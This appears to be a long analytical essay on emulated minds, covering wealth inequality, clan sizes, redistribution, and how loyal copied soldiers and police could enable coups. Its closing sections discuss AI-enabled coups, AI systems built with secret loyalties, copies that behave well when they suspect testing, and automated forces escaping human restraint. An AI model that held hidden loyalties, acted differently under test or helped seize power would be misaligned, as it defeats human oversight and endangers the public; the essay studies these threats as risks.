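New companies have partly counteracted the growth of inequality, because their founders often become richer than the heirs of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns. Whether that applies to emulations depends on their legal status. A free em who founded a successful company could still become richer than those heirs, but an owned em's success would add to its owner's existing fortune.

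Inequality between countries could grow too. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how made their plentiful labour more productive. Once machines can replace labour, this advantage would disappear, and each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

### Who wins if everyone saves the same amount

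Even if people had equal saving rates and equal opportunities, their fortunes would become unequal because they take different risks. An investor who follows the *Kelly rule* risks the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which also gives the fastest long-run growth.

Suppose a repeated coin toss pays a profit of $2 for every $1 staked if it comes up heads, and takes the stake if it comes up tails. A player who bets everything each time has the highest average winnings but goes broke at the first tails. Betting half of one's wealth gives no typical growth, because a win doubles it and a loss halves it. Under the Kelly rule, a player bets a quarter, which gives typical growth of about 6% per toss. A cautious player who bets a tenth gets about 4%. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the Kelly player has 361 times their starting wealth and the cautious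 player has 47 times.

Trammell and Patel apply this to all the world's capital. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and at least some people invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, the probability that those people together own at least 99% of the world's capital approaches certainty over time. The same is true of any other fraction below 100%. If richer people instead have access to better investments, the group narrows to those who were richest at the start.

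The result applies to the very long run and doesn't give a date by which the Kelly investors would own half of everything. It also requires people to stick to a strategy for generations, which human families rarely do. Trammell and Patel expect more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the money. An em that could keep running for centuries might be able to follow the strategy itself, without relying on heirs.

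### How large the largest fortune could become

In *Future Wealth Inequity* (Overcoming Bias, January 2012), Hanson estimates how unequal wealth among ems might be. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the fraction of people who own more than some amount w is proportional to w^(−a), where a is the *tail exponent*. If a is 1, fortunes ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if a is 1.4, they are about 25 times as rare, so a lower exponent means more inequality. Hanson puts today's exponent for individual wealth at about 1.4 and expects it to fall to about 1 among ems, as it already has for firms and cities.

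To see what this does to the largest fortune, suppose the power law holds for all N people and the smallest fortune is m. The fraction of people with more than w is then (m/w)^a. The richest person's fortune is roughly the level that only one person reaches, so N × (m/w)^a = 1, which gives w = m × N^(1/a). Average wealth is m × a/(a − 1). Dividing the largest fortune by total wealth gives

top share ≈ ((a − 1)/a) × N^(1/a − 1).

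With 7 billion people and an exponent of 1.4, the richest person owns about 0.04% of the world's wealth.

This formula doesn't work at an exponent of 1 because the average it relies on becomes infinite. At that exponent, the second-richest person has about half as much as the richest, the third-richest a third as much, and so on. Total wealth among N people is therefore about the largest fortune times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). That sum is roughly ln N, so the richest person holds about 1/ln N of the total, or 4.4% for 7 billion people. In Hanson's 2012 figures, the largest fortune would rise from $75 billion to about $7.5 trillion, out of $200 trillion.

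By the same arithmetic, the richest 620 million people own half of all wealth if the exponent is 1.4, but only about 63,000 people do if it is 1. If the population grew to a trillion with the exponent still at 1, the richest holder's share would fall to 3.6%, but fewer than one in a million people would own half the wealth. These figures look more precise than they are, because real wealth follows a power law only among large fortunes.

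Hanson's reason for expecting the exponent to fall is that human fortunes don't last. Overcoming Bias' *Old Money Goes Broke* gives a simple equation for the change in a person's wealth:

w′ = s × w + c × (1 − w)

Here w is wealth relative to the average, s is a random gain or loss that averages zero, and c is the strength of whatever pulls fortunes back towards the average. If σ² is the yearly variance of the random part, the equation gives a tail exponent of 1 + 2c/σ². With yearly swings of 20%, a pull of only 0.8% a year gives an exponent of 1.4, and removing that pull lowers the exponent to 1.

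Among humans, inequality is limited because people spend more as they get richer, then die and leave their money to heirs with different habits. An em could live, with the same habits, for as long as it could pay for its upkeep. Hanson thinks some would reinvest most of their wealth roughly as the Kelly rule recommends. That makes a lower exponent, and so greater inequality, quite likely if ems can own property. If humans own all the ems, the argument is much weaker, because the owners still die.

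The exponent for human wealth seems to have changed little in more than a century. Overcoming Bias reports recent estimates of 1.3 to 1.5, similar to what the economist Vilfredo Pareto found in the 1890s. In a population of 7 billion, that range would give the richest person about 0.02% to 0.12% of all wealth.

The exponent can fall below 1. Hanson's equation treats differences in growth as luck, but if richer owners earn higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, large fortunes keep growing faster than the average and the distribution never stabilizes. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality* notes that market shares within most product categories have exponents below 1. At an exponent of one half, the largest holder would own about 61% of the total. Hanson still expects no individual to own more than a third of all wealth, but this is his judgement and doesn't follow from the equation.

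### A simulated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) tests some of these forces together in a model of AI and robots. The model follows 2,000 households for 600 periods, while the share of tasks that machines do rises from 50% to about 95%. Households spend 85% of their income from work but only 35% of that from capital. Investment returns vary across households with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a household that does well one year will probably do well the next. In each period, poor newcomers replace about 2% of households, which breaks up some fortunes.

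In the simulation without redistribution, the wealth Gini levels off at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own 24% of the wealth. The tail exponent is about 1.5. Trammell and Patel instead expect inequality to keep growing.

Inequality among owners stays limited in Wossnig's model partly because machines and workers are gross complements, so returns fall as capital accumulates and labour becomes relatively scarce. The replacement of households also limits inequality, as the pull does in Hanson's equation. Ems that lived indefinitely would remove this second limit, and copying them would remove the scarcity of labour that causes returns to fall.

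The level of inequality depends heavily on how much returns differ, which Wossnig takes from studies of present-day households:

| Standard deviation of returns | Wealth Gini | Richest 1% own | Richest 10% own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

In about 1,150 runs with varied assumptions, the spread of returns had by far the largest influence on the Gini. Its sensitivity score was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for how long good or bad returns last and about 0.11 for household turnover. Wossnig acknowledges that returns to wealth are among the least settled inputs. The baseline Gini is also lower than the 0.75 that Trammell and Patel give for the United States today, and close to the 0.6 at which the simulation starts. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how unequal an automated economy would be, but it supports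 the claim that persistent differences in returns matter a great deal.

In a second version, AI owners can keep charging well above cost for their software, and this income amounts to about 13% of output. The Gini is 0.60 if the owners live in the country and 0.54 if they live abroad, because the domestic figures then exclude the richest beneficiaries. Foreign owners eventually hold about 70% of the country's capital if they reinvest all of this income there, but none if they spend it all on imported goods.

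This permanent income for software owners contradicts the long-run result of Growiec and colleagues, in which the software share falls to zero. For emulations, Wossnig's assumption is more accurate only if the best saved state has no good substitutes.

### Whether today's owners would stay the owners

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks several of them are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that humans keep most of the capital, make sensible investment decisions in a world of much cleverer minds, and can rely on courts to protect fortunes of any size. If AIs can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything, even if nobody steals from humans. If AIs can't, he doubts that an economy they run could work properly.

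Growiec and colleagues consider a similar case, in which AIs control their own income and accumulate capital alongside humans. Inequality among humans might then rise at first and later fall. But the human share of the economy would shrink towards zero, so a low Gini coefficient among humans would be poor evidence that they were doing well.

Mowshowitz's criticism limits the prediction about who will own the world, but it doesn't undermine the mechanism that makes owners' wealth diverge. If ems or AIs can own capital, they compete with other savers, and may be very good at it. He also questions whether inequality would matter if everybody had plenty, and says he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth. He does accept that great wealth can become political power, and that this is a reason for concern.

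Ems could save more than humans mainly because their upkeep is cheap. Suppose a human and a free em each own $500,000 and earn 20% a year, which gives each an income of $100,000. The em spends $10,000 on upkeep and saves 90%, while the human spends $40,000 and saves 60%. If these saving rates stay constant, the em will be 11 times as rich as the human after 40 years. If their spending stays constant in dollars instead, the human's saving rate will rise towards the em's, and the em will never be more than one and a half times as rich.

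## Large clans and how inequality among copies is counted

If copying pushes wages down to the cost of upkeep, it does so for nearly every kind of worker, so pay would be much more equal among ems than among humans. But their clans would be extremely unequal, so whether the em economy counts as equal depends on whether we compare individual workers or clans.

### Equal pay, unequal clans

Hanson's range for em wages, from upkeep to about four times upkeep, puts a ceiling on wage inequality. Suppose a fraction p of workers earn 4 and the rest earn 1. The Gini coefficient is then

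4p / (1 + 3p) − p,

which is highest when a third of the workers earn 4. Its value there is also one third, and no other way of spreading wages over that range gives a higher one. Income in the United States today is less equal than that.

The ceiling applies only to ems that run at the same speed. Hanson expects speeds and lifespans to be much less equal than they are among humans. Managers would run fast to coordinate more tasks, and speeds would cluster at levels about eight times apart. A manager one level above a clerk would need about eight times the clerk's pay just to cover its hardware.

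Clans can be unequal even if all their members earn the same wage. Hanson cautions, in a passage from his book quoted by Econlib, that wealth inequality need not fall along with wage inequality. Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution* explains that one clan can be better off than another because its average member is better off, or because it has more members, resources and respect. Hanson expects clans to differ little in how well off their average members are, but enormously in size. At equal wages, a clan with a billion members would have a billion times the income of a clan with one.

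Caplan doubts that clans would exist in this sense, arguing on Econlib that ems would belong to their human owners' teams and own nothing themselves. A clan's size would then indicate how much its owners collect, and inequality between clans would be inequality between owners.

### Why most ems might come from a few hundred people

In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson imagines trillions of ems or more, most of them from a few hundred well-known clans. The scenario in his book is slightly less extreme, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans.

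Hanson thinks the members of a clan would share a reputation, so a client who got good work from one copy would have reason to trust another. People might also prefer to deal with the few hundred types they had known all their lives, much as foragers mostly dealt with people they knew. According to Hanson's summary of the book, large clans would each go by a single name, such as "John", and would discriminate against rarer clans.

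His main evidence is that a few brands dominate most product markets, and he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. Kohli and Sah (2006), in *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares*, studied 1,171 brands in 91 categories of food and sporting goods, from breakfast cereals to rifles. They fitted each category with the formula

market share = A × (a + rank)^(−b).

The tail exponent is 1/b, so a large b means a few brands take most of the sales. Hanson found tail exponents below 1 in 83% of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate. The largest market share of any brand was 75%.

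The exponents make these markets look more concentrated than they are. In 17 of the 48 food categories, Kohli and Sah capped b at 10 because higher values hardly improved the fit. If a were zero, b = 10 would give the leading brand 99.9% of sales. But in one such category, with 12 brands, a is about 29, and the fitted curve gives the leader about 27% and the top three about 61%. That is still concentrated, so the data support Hanson's general claim better than they support any particular exponent.

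Groceries are also a weak guide to labour. The food data come from one urban market in the southwestern United States between 1993 and 1995, and leave out brands with less than 1% of sales. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship*, a newer study of 790 categories, found that market shares are more equal where customers buy in high volume and less equal where prices are high. If the same were true of workers, clans might be more equal in occupations where employers hire millions of workers.

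Even if only three clans dominated each occupation, a thousand occupations would have room for 3,000 clans. For there to be only 300 clans, each would have to lead ten occupations on average. That is possible, since a clan only has to train one copy in each new trade. A reader of Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism* worried that 100 originals would be too few. The reply was that a thousand humans, with a thousand ways to train and tweak them, should be plenty.

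### Whether one clan could hold more than a third

Hanson guesses that no individual would own more than a third of all wealth, and he applies the same limit to clans and their share of all ems. He doesn't derive the limit in either case. If clan sizes have a tail exponent of 1, the largest of 1,000 clans has about 13% of all ems, and the largest of 300 has about 16%. The largest clan would reach a third only if there were about 11 clans.

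Hanson's guess is less likely to hold at lower exponents. With 1,000 clans, the largest has a third of the total when the exponent is about 0.72. Exponents this low are common within product categories, so the guess holds only if a clan that dominates one occupation doesn't dominate most others.

This seems to be true for firms. Overcoming Bias notes that the sizes of all firms together follow a power law with an exponent near 1, even though single categories are more concentrated, and infers that firms do badly when they handle too many categories. Suppose the sizes of 1,000 em occupations also follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The largest occupation then employs 13% of ems, so a clan with three quarters of its jobs and no others makes up only 10% of all ems. To make up a third, a clan would need three quarters of the jobs in each of the 15 or so largest occupations.

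A clan might spread across trades more easily than a firm, because each copy has to understand only one. But the clan would have to be the best, or nearly the best, at each trade. Hanson estimated that the best person at a task is only about 3% more productive than the runner-up, so copies of a brilliant lawyer who was only a very good engineer would lose engineering jobs to another clan. This makes the one-third limit plausible, and supports it better than the brand data does.

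Population growth wouldn't do much to lower the largest clan's share. Overcoming Bias argues that the largest holder's share shrinks as the number of holders grows, but copying adds members to existing clans rather than creating new ones.

### What to count

Suppose 99 people earn 100 each, and the hundredth now exists as a clan of 1,000 copies earning 10 each. The 99 people earn 9,900 in total and the clan earns 10,000.

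The copies are poor if each one is counted as a separate person, since each earns a tenth of what a human earns. If the whole clan is counted as one person, it has just over half of all income and is 100 times as rich as anyone else. The Gini coefficients are fairly close, at 0.41 for the first method and 0.49 for the second, even though the copies are the poor group under the first and the clan is the rich one under the second.

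Neither calculation subtracts upkeep. If a copy costs 9 a year to run and a human needs 40, the clan has 1,000 left after upkeep and the humans have 5,940. The clan then has only about 14% of all discretionary income.

Counting by head is also flawed because a clan can choose how many copies it runs. One copy at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 copies at human speed. The table assumes that both arrangements do the same work for the same total pay. One unit of computing is the amount needed to run one em at human speed.

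| Income per | Each human | 1,000 copies at human speed | One copy at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Original person | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Year of subjective time | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Unit of computing | Not applicable | 10 | 10 |

The clan could replace its one fast, very rich copy with 1,000 slow, poor ones without earning any less. Short-lived copies would distort the count further, because a clan that filled one job with a new copy every day would create 365 minds a year, each with one day's pay.

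A commenter on Overcoming Bias concludes that it makes no sense to ask how many ems exist, because computers would start and erase copies as tasks required. This is a good objection to counting minds, but not to measuring subjective time or computing, whose totals stay the same however a clan divides its work.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively add that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, subjective time is a good unit for measuring how well ems live. Computing power would be easier to measure, but inefficient software uses more of it to produce the same experience, and humans don't need it to have experiences.

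Counting by either unit doesn't show who holds power. In the comments on Hanson's post, a reader asks whether a clan is more like a person or a family. Hanson assumes that copies can't share memories formed after they split, which makes a clan more like a family. Bostrom and Shulman point out that closely related copies might still share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation, just as people today are responsible for what they did years ago.

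The best unit for measuring inequality depends on the question. A copy can be miserable even if its clan is rich, so for welfare it makes sense to count subjective time. For bargaining power and political influence, it makes more sense to count clans if their members act together, or owners if the ems are property.

### Transfers from humans to the largest clans

Tax and benefit systems mostly compare the incomes of individuals. Overcoming Bias points out that typical ems would be poorer in money than the poorest humans, so a system that treated everyone alike would move money from humans to ems.

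In the example, suppose a government taxes all income at 20% and divides the proceeds equally among the 1,099 minds. Each human's income falls from 100 to about 84, and each copy's rises from 10 to 11.6. The clan's share of all income rises from 50% to 58%. If the government instead gave an equal amount for each original person, the clan's share would fall to 40%. But each copy would be left with about 8, less than its upkeep of 9, so the clan would have to shut down or slow some copies.

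Hanson also expects that transfers based on individual income would take from the descendants of less successful humans and give to the descendants of the most successful. Most humans who made ems would make only a few and give them comfortable incomes, while a small number of very successful people would give rise to huge clans living near subsistence.

The transfers might not even help the copies. In the earlier economy, where each copy costs 1 to maintain, copying stops at 10,000 copies, when the wage has fallen to 1. With a stipend of 0.5, a copy could get by on a wage of 0.5, so clans would keep copying until there were 40,000 copies. The stipends would then cost 20,000 in total, compared with 5,000 if the number of copies had stayed at 10,000. That 20,000 is everything the owners of land and factories would earn, and no copy would be better off.

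Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If the population grows fast enough, the number of claimants is effectively unlimited, and an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. They conclude that a basic income would soon require rules on reproduction.

A government could instead pay according to need, but "need" is ambiguous. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. A government trying to fund as many years of life as possible would get 120 times as many from the same energy by supporting digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a government could fairly give humans a higher basic income because they need more to survive. Need in this sense is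 closer to how people usually think about disability or old age, and using it would protect humans better. It would also be expensive, and Hanson warns that governments might encourage or even require aid recipients to become ems, since ems are cheaper to support.

### Whether anyone would redistribute between clans

Hanson expects little redistribution based on clan size. Governments hardly ever take from families with many descendants to give to families with few, or from big nations, cities and firms to give to small ones. He thinks clans would mostly handle inequality among their own members, which would leave small differences in average income between clans.

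Hanson suggests that people care most about inequality between the families of a nation because it resembles the situations in which foragers shared food. He says this is one of the smallest kinds of inequality, only a third as large in the United States as inequality between siblings. A commenter on his post objects that the research compared adult siblings with whole groups of siblings, not with households in the usual sense. Another commenter points out that income taxes fall mostly on individuals, regardless of how rich their relatives are.

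Hanson's other evidence is that big increases in top tax rates over the last two centuries mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate, for example, jumped from 15% to 67% in 1917. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes a study by Juliana Londoño Vélez that uses the same threshold and finds that the increases lasted after the wars ended. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, the average top rate in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%. Hanson tentatively infers that redistribution between clans in an em city might depend on how often the city fought large wars.

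The effect of war on taxes varied between countries. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* compares 20 developed economies and finds that those whose factories and other capital suffered severe damage raised taxes on the rich much less, because they wanted to rebuild. The usual explanation for why wars raised these taxes may also not apply to ems. In Stanford FSI's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Kenneth Scheve argues that mass armies made it seem fair to tax the rich, and that wars fought with drones and professional soldiers won't have this effect. If a single clan supplied all the soldiers in an em war, most other ems would have made no comparable sacrifice. The clan might ask for compensation even though it could already be the largest in the city.

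A bigger problem is that clans may not resemble families. Hanson himself expects them to borrow money, answer for debts, negotiate wages and take part in politics as units. Few large families do any of this, but large companies do most of it, and governments tax companies' profits and sometimes break up dominant firms. Hanson is probably right that nobody would tax a clan just for having many members, but a clan that controlled most of an occupation's jobs would look more like a monopoly, which governments have often acted against.

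## How loyal copies could turn ownership into control of force

A government that wants to break up a dominant clan needs judges to enforce the order and police to back them up. If most judges and police officers were ems, the clan or its owners might be the ones supplying them, and whoever owned the copies could then control the police.

### Why rulers need other people

A general who wants to seize power needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them, and civil servants and engineers to keep working afterwards. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. In Filan's 2025 interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, points out that military coups fail when the rest of society and the other parts of government don't go along with them.

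Hanson describes the same check from the ruler's side in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a 2021 blog post. Governments fall when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion, so a totalitarian government tries to stop people from telling each other that they would join. It controls schools and the news, hides spies in the population, and packs people together so that somebody overhears everything. It also has to watch its own officials, who are best placed to rebel.

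Copied staff would weaken this check. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Suppose instead that the officers are 1,000 copies of one person, fresh from the same saved state and given the same order. They will nearly all decide the same way, so the chance that nobody raises the alarm is close to 99%. The plotters can also find out in advance what the copies will do by giving the order to one of them in a staged rehearsal.

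Human officers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent. That is why real coups succeed much more often than 1 time in 23,000. But a human plotter can't rehearse the coup on the actual officers and then erase their memory of it.

### How one loyal person could become an army

Shulman's 2010 paper explains how someone could build a force like this. He calls it a *superorganism*, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

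Testers put copies of one emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, until they have a clear picture of its loyalties. They then make as many copies of the saved, tested state as they need. Each copy works for a short time and is replaced by a fresh copy of that state before its experiences can change its views.

If copies pass a million varied tests without one betrayal, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 3 in a million. At that rate, an army of a million copies that each faced one such temptation a day might still have three betrayals a day, but the other soldiers could probably deal with them.

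This works only if the tests resemble the real situations. A soldier might obey every order except one to fire on her home town, and testers would discover this only if they thought to test that order. A copy that suspects it is being tested also has a reason to behave well. Even a complete recording of the em's brain activity may not help much, because it wouldn't necessarily show what the em intended to do.

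Resetting also has a drawback, because each copy loses whatever it has learned. A guard can start every day from the same state, but a detective on a year-long case needs to remember her work. For long jobs in general, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the em has learned what it needs and making the working copies from that. But by then the detective has spent months on the case and may have grown sympathetic to the suspects, so somebody has to test her again. Over decades, the whole force would have the same problem, since a police officer whose memories stopped in 2060 wouldn't be much use in 2080.

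Shulman gives several reasons why an em might accept deletion. Some people think psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects.

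Even a selfish em would have some reason to create a loyal group. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

### Why such groups might outcompete others

People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An em's owner or clan could take regular snapshots of it and identify the one from its most productive moment. Whenever a short task came up, they could start a copy from that snapshot, delete the copy when the task was done, and give its hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

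Suppose that in the earlier worked example, where upkeep is 1, peak-state copies do twice as much work as ordinary ones on the same hardware. Adding more of them stays profitable until an ordinary copy's work is worth only 0.5. Ordinary copies would then earn half of what they cost to run, and any that lived on wages alone would have to shut down. Ems with savings or land could survive longer.

Training could widen the gap. Shulman imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different educations, using the best performers as templates for the next generation and deleting the rest. Engineers could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery. Most changes would leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If productivity varied between training methods with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 32% better than average,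 and the best of a million about 49% better. Some of that advantage would be luck, and later rounds would probably bring smaller gains.

A country could ban these practices, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine the ban. He assumes that an em economy might double in weeks, so a country that allowed mass deletion could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then have to drop their bans or risk being dominated.

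How quickly a country that bans deletion would fall behind depends on the speed of growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows deletion doubles its economy twice as fast. If the doubling times are one month and two months, its economy will be 64 times as large as its rival's after a year. If they are 18 and 36 months, it will be only 26% larger. Monthly doubling looks unlikely, for the reasons Caplan gave, so countries with bans would probably have years to respond, though they would still be under pressure.

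### What a ruler could do with loyal copies

Shulman expects that a ruler could use billions of copies of a few saved states to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy that all thought alike. There could even be one observer for each of the other residents.

Ems could watch humans cheaply. Watching one person around the clock takes about 4.2 human guards on 40-hour weeks, or roughly $210,000 a year if each guard costs $50,000. If an em's upkeep is $10,000 a year, one machine could do the job for about a twentieth of that, with fresh copies replacing tired ones.

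Watching ems would be much more expensive, because the observers would cost as much to run as the workers. In the worked example, 10,000 workers leave an income of 10,000 for the owners of land and factories. An observer for each worker would use up all of it. Checking each worker a tenth of the time would cost only 1,000, and might deter workers almost as well if they couldn't tell when someone was watching.

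Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. In Shulman's example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack would destroy the victim, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers were ordinary people, each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, since it could use resources captured in the war to build new hardware and replace its members.

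This example leaves out other countries. An attacker that lost 90% of its hardware would need more than three doublings to recover without spoils, or about five years if hardware doubles every 18 months. Any third power could attack in the meantime. The example also assumes that the ems make the decision. A human owner with an army of copies would have no backup and could still die in the retaliation.

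How a state used its loyal copies would depend on what its rulers wanted. According to Shulman, copied police could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but they could also maintain an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The claim that such a regime would be permanent is harder to justify than the claim that it would be appalling. Hanson argues in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that spying and control make a totalitarian society less efficient, so it can lose to outside competitors. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky concedes that the idea of societies staying stable for billions of years is one of the weakest points in his series of essays on how advanced AI could shape the far future.

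Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier to form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Rival states could form one by agreement, using joint inspection teams, or one state could impose it by conquest. Either way, the regime would have no competitors to bring it down, so Hanson's main safeguard would be gone. The regime would still have to keep retraining and retesting its police, and over a long enough period it could make a mistake.

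### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered the paper in another blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values on a large scale.

His general argument draws on biology and human organisations. The parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team or firm share them more closely than the members of a nation do. Successful systems often enforce loyalty at small scales but achieve much less at larger ones, which suggests that large-scale loyalty is hard to achieve. Even perfect agreement about values wouldn't guarantee good coordination, because people with the same goal can still get in one another's way.

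Values may not separate neatly from the rest of a mind. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures them as a small file that is easy to copy into every part of a large system. But when parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. If shared values proved worth that effort, Hanson would expect groups that share them to become somewhat larger than today's, but still far too small for one group to run the world.

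He also makes two objections about ems in particular:

- Constant resetting would slow innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a group keeps only one version, it will choose the em that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist.
- Selecting for loyalty could damage other abilities. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. Pushing them further in that direction would probably cost something else, such as mental agility.

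Finally, Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more easily. Farmers have always faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and this never required them to be devoted to a superorganism. Ems can also agree to the terms of a copy's life before it exists, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay its way. That would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but it would take much less selection than producing total devotion. Ems would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort.

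In a note added later, Hanson concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained em. These copies could more easily agree on values and coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason to expect this to spread to much larger scales.

### How much loyalty each result requires

Hanson's reply works well against the idea that evolution leads to one mind running everything, but much less well against the danger of a coup, because a coup needs loyalty from only a small part of society.

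| Result | Who has to share the ruler's or the group's aims |
|---|---|
| Peak-state copies for short tasks | Nobody, if each copy agrees in advance to end after the job |
| Training experiments that delete the failures | The copies in the experiment, unless an owner can force them |
| Seizing a government | Soldiers, police, and anyone who could cut off their power or computers |
| Governing afterwards | The same groups, plus enough officials |
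| A war that kills 90% of the attacker's population | Those who give the order and those who could stop them |
| Preventing change forever | The security services of every major power, indefinitely |

Contracts could replace loyalty in the first row, and often in the second, but not when the task is to overthrow the courts that enforce contracts. A soldier who obeys only because of a contract has no reason to help the side that is destroying the legal system. For this purpose, shared values would be worth having, even if they made the soldiers less creative.

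The difficulty of merging copies back into one mind doesn't protect against a coup either, because the copies would never need to be merged. A ruler could train 50 copies of one loyal person in 50 different jobs, test each trained version and then copy it. These versions might be worse at their jobs than the best specialists, but that would matter much less against unarmed civilians than against a strong foreign army.

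Using several versions changes the risk to the ruler. Suppose each version has an independent 1% chance of disloyalty that the tests missed. If a force of a million copies comes from one version, there is a 1% chance that all of it will turn on the ruler. If it comes from 50 versions in equal numbers, the chance that at least one version is disloyal rises to about 39%, but each disloyal version makes up only 20,000 copies. Those 20,000 could still stop a coup if they ran the communications or the power supply. So a ruler who wanted obedience would prefer a few well-tested originals, even though using many would be safer for everyone else.

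Shulman's most alarming political claim needs much weaker assumptions than his economic claims do. Copied soldiers would be dangerous if one government, company or clan had a loyal force larger than anybody else's, even if superorganisms never took over the market.

### What carries over from AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studies the same danger with AI systems in place of ems. Its argument also starts from the need for human cooperation. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent.

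The paper describes three conditions that would make ownership more likely to turn into control of force. Institutions might use AI workers that are loyal only to the person at the top. Somebody might build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. A small group could then build its own military force, take over an existing one, or gradually remove the checks on a government it already leads.

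*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could end this reliance. It adds that a leading company or country could also use economic means to make a temporary advantage permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation. Shulman's 2010 paper was about ems, but in a 2024 interview with Wiblin he discussed how hard it is to prevent coups once AI has become key to the military and police.

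The sole-access route applies to ems with little change. If one party held the only saved state of a brilliant strategist, it could run 10,000 copies of her while its rivals had none. This advantage would last only as long as the developer's lead, which might be short. The economic route also applies to ems, because it depends on cheap copying.

Loyalty to one leader would be harder to arrange in emulations than in AI systems. A developer can train an AI system to obey, but engineers could make only limited changes to an emulation, so a ruler would have to find someone who was already loyal and copy them. *Uploading*, an essay on ethics and AI, points out that emulations aren't aligned with humans, or even with one another, because humans aren't aligned with other humans.

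A ruler who can copy soldiers needs only one competent fanatic, or a few dozen for different jobs, instead of a million human recruits, many of whom would have doubts. Most large countries could probably supply some suitable fanatics. Keeping their loyalty would be harder than finding them, since a fanatic might be devoted to a religion, a nation or an idea of the leader that the real leader failed to live up to. The ruler could lose the whole army at once by breaking a promise.

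The soldiers might also be more loyal to one another than to the ruler. A ruler who replaced a mixed army with copies of one person would depend on a single clan, which could demand a share of power or take all of it. A human who uses AI to seize power runs a similar risk, because there may be no human forces left to restrain the AI. The risk seems greater with ems because they would start out with human ambitions.

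Copied police could be secretly loyal to someone other than the state they serve. The person scanned might have hidden her real allegiance, or the company that supplied the police might have chosen someone devoted to its founder. Repeated testing could expose this, because testers could tell one copy that the founder had already taken power and see what she did next. But a government that bought its police from a company might see only the test results the company chose to show it.

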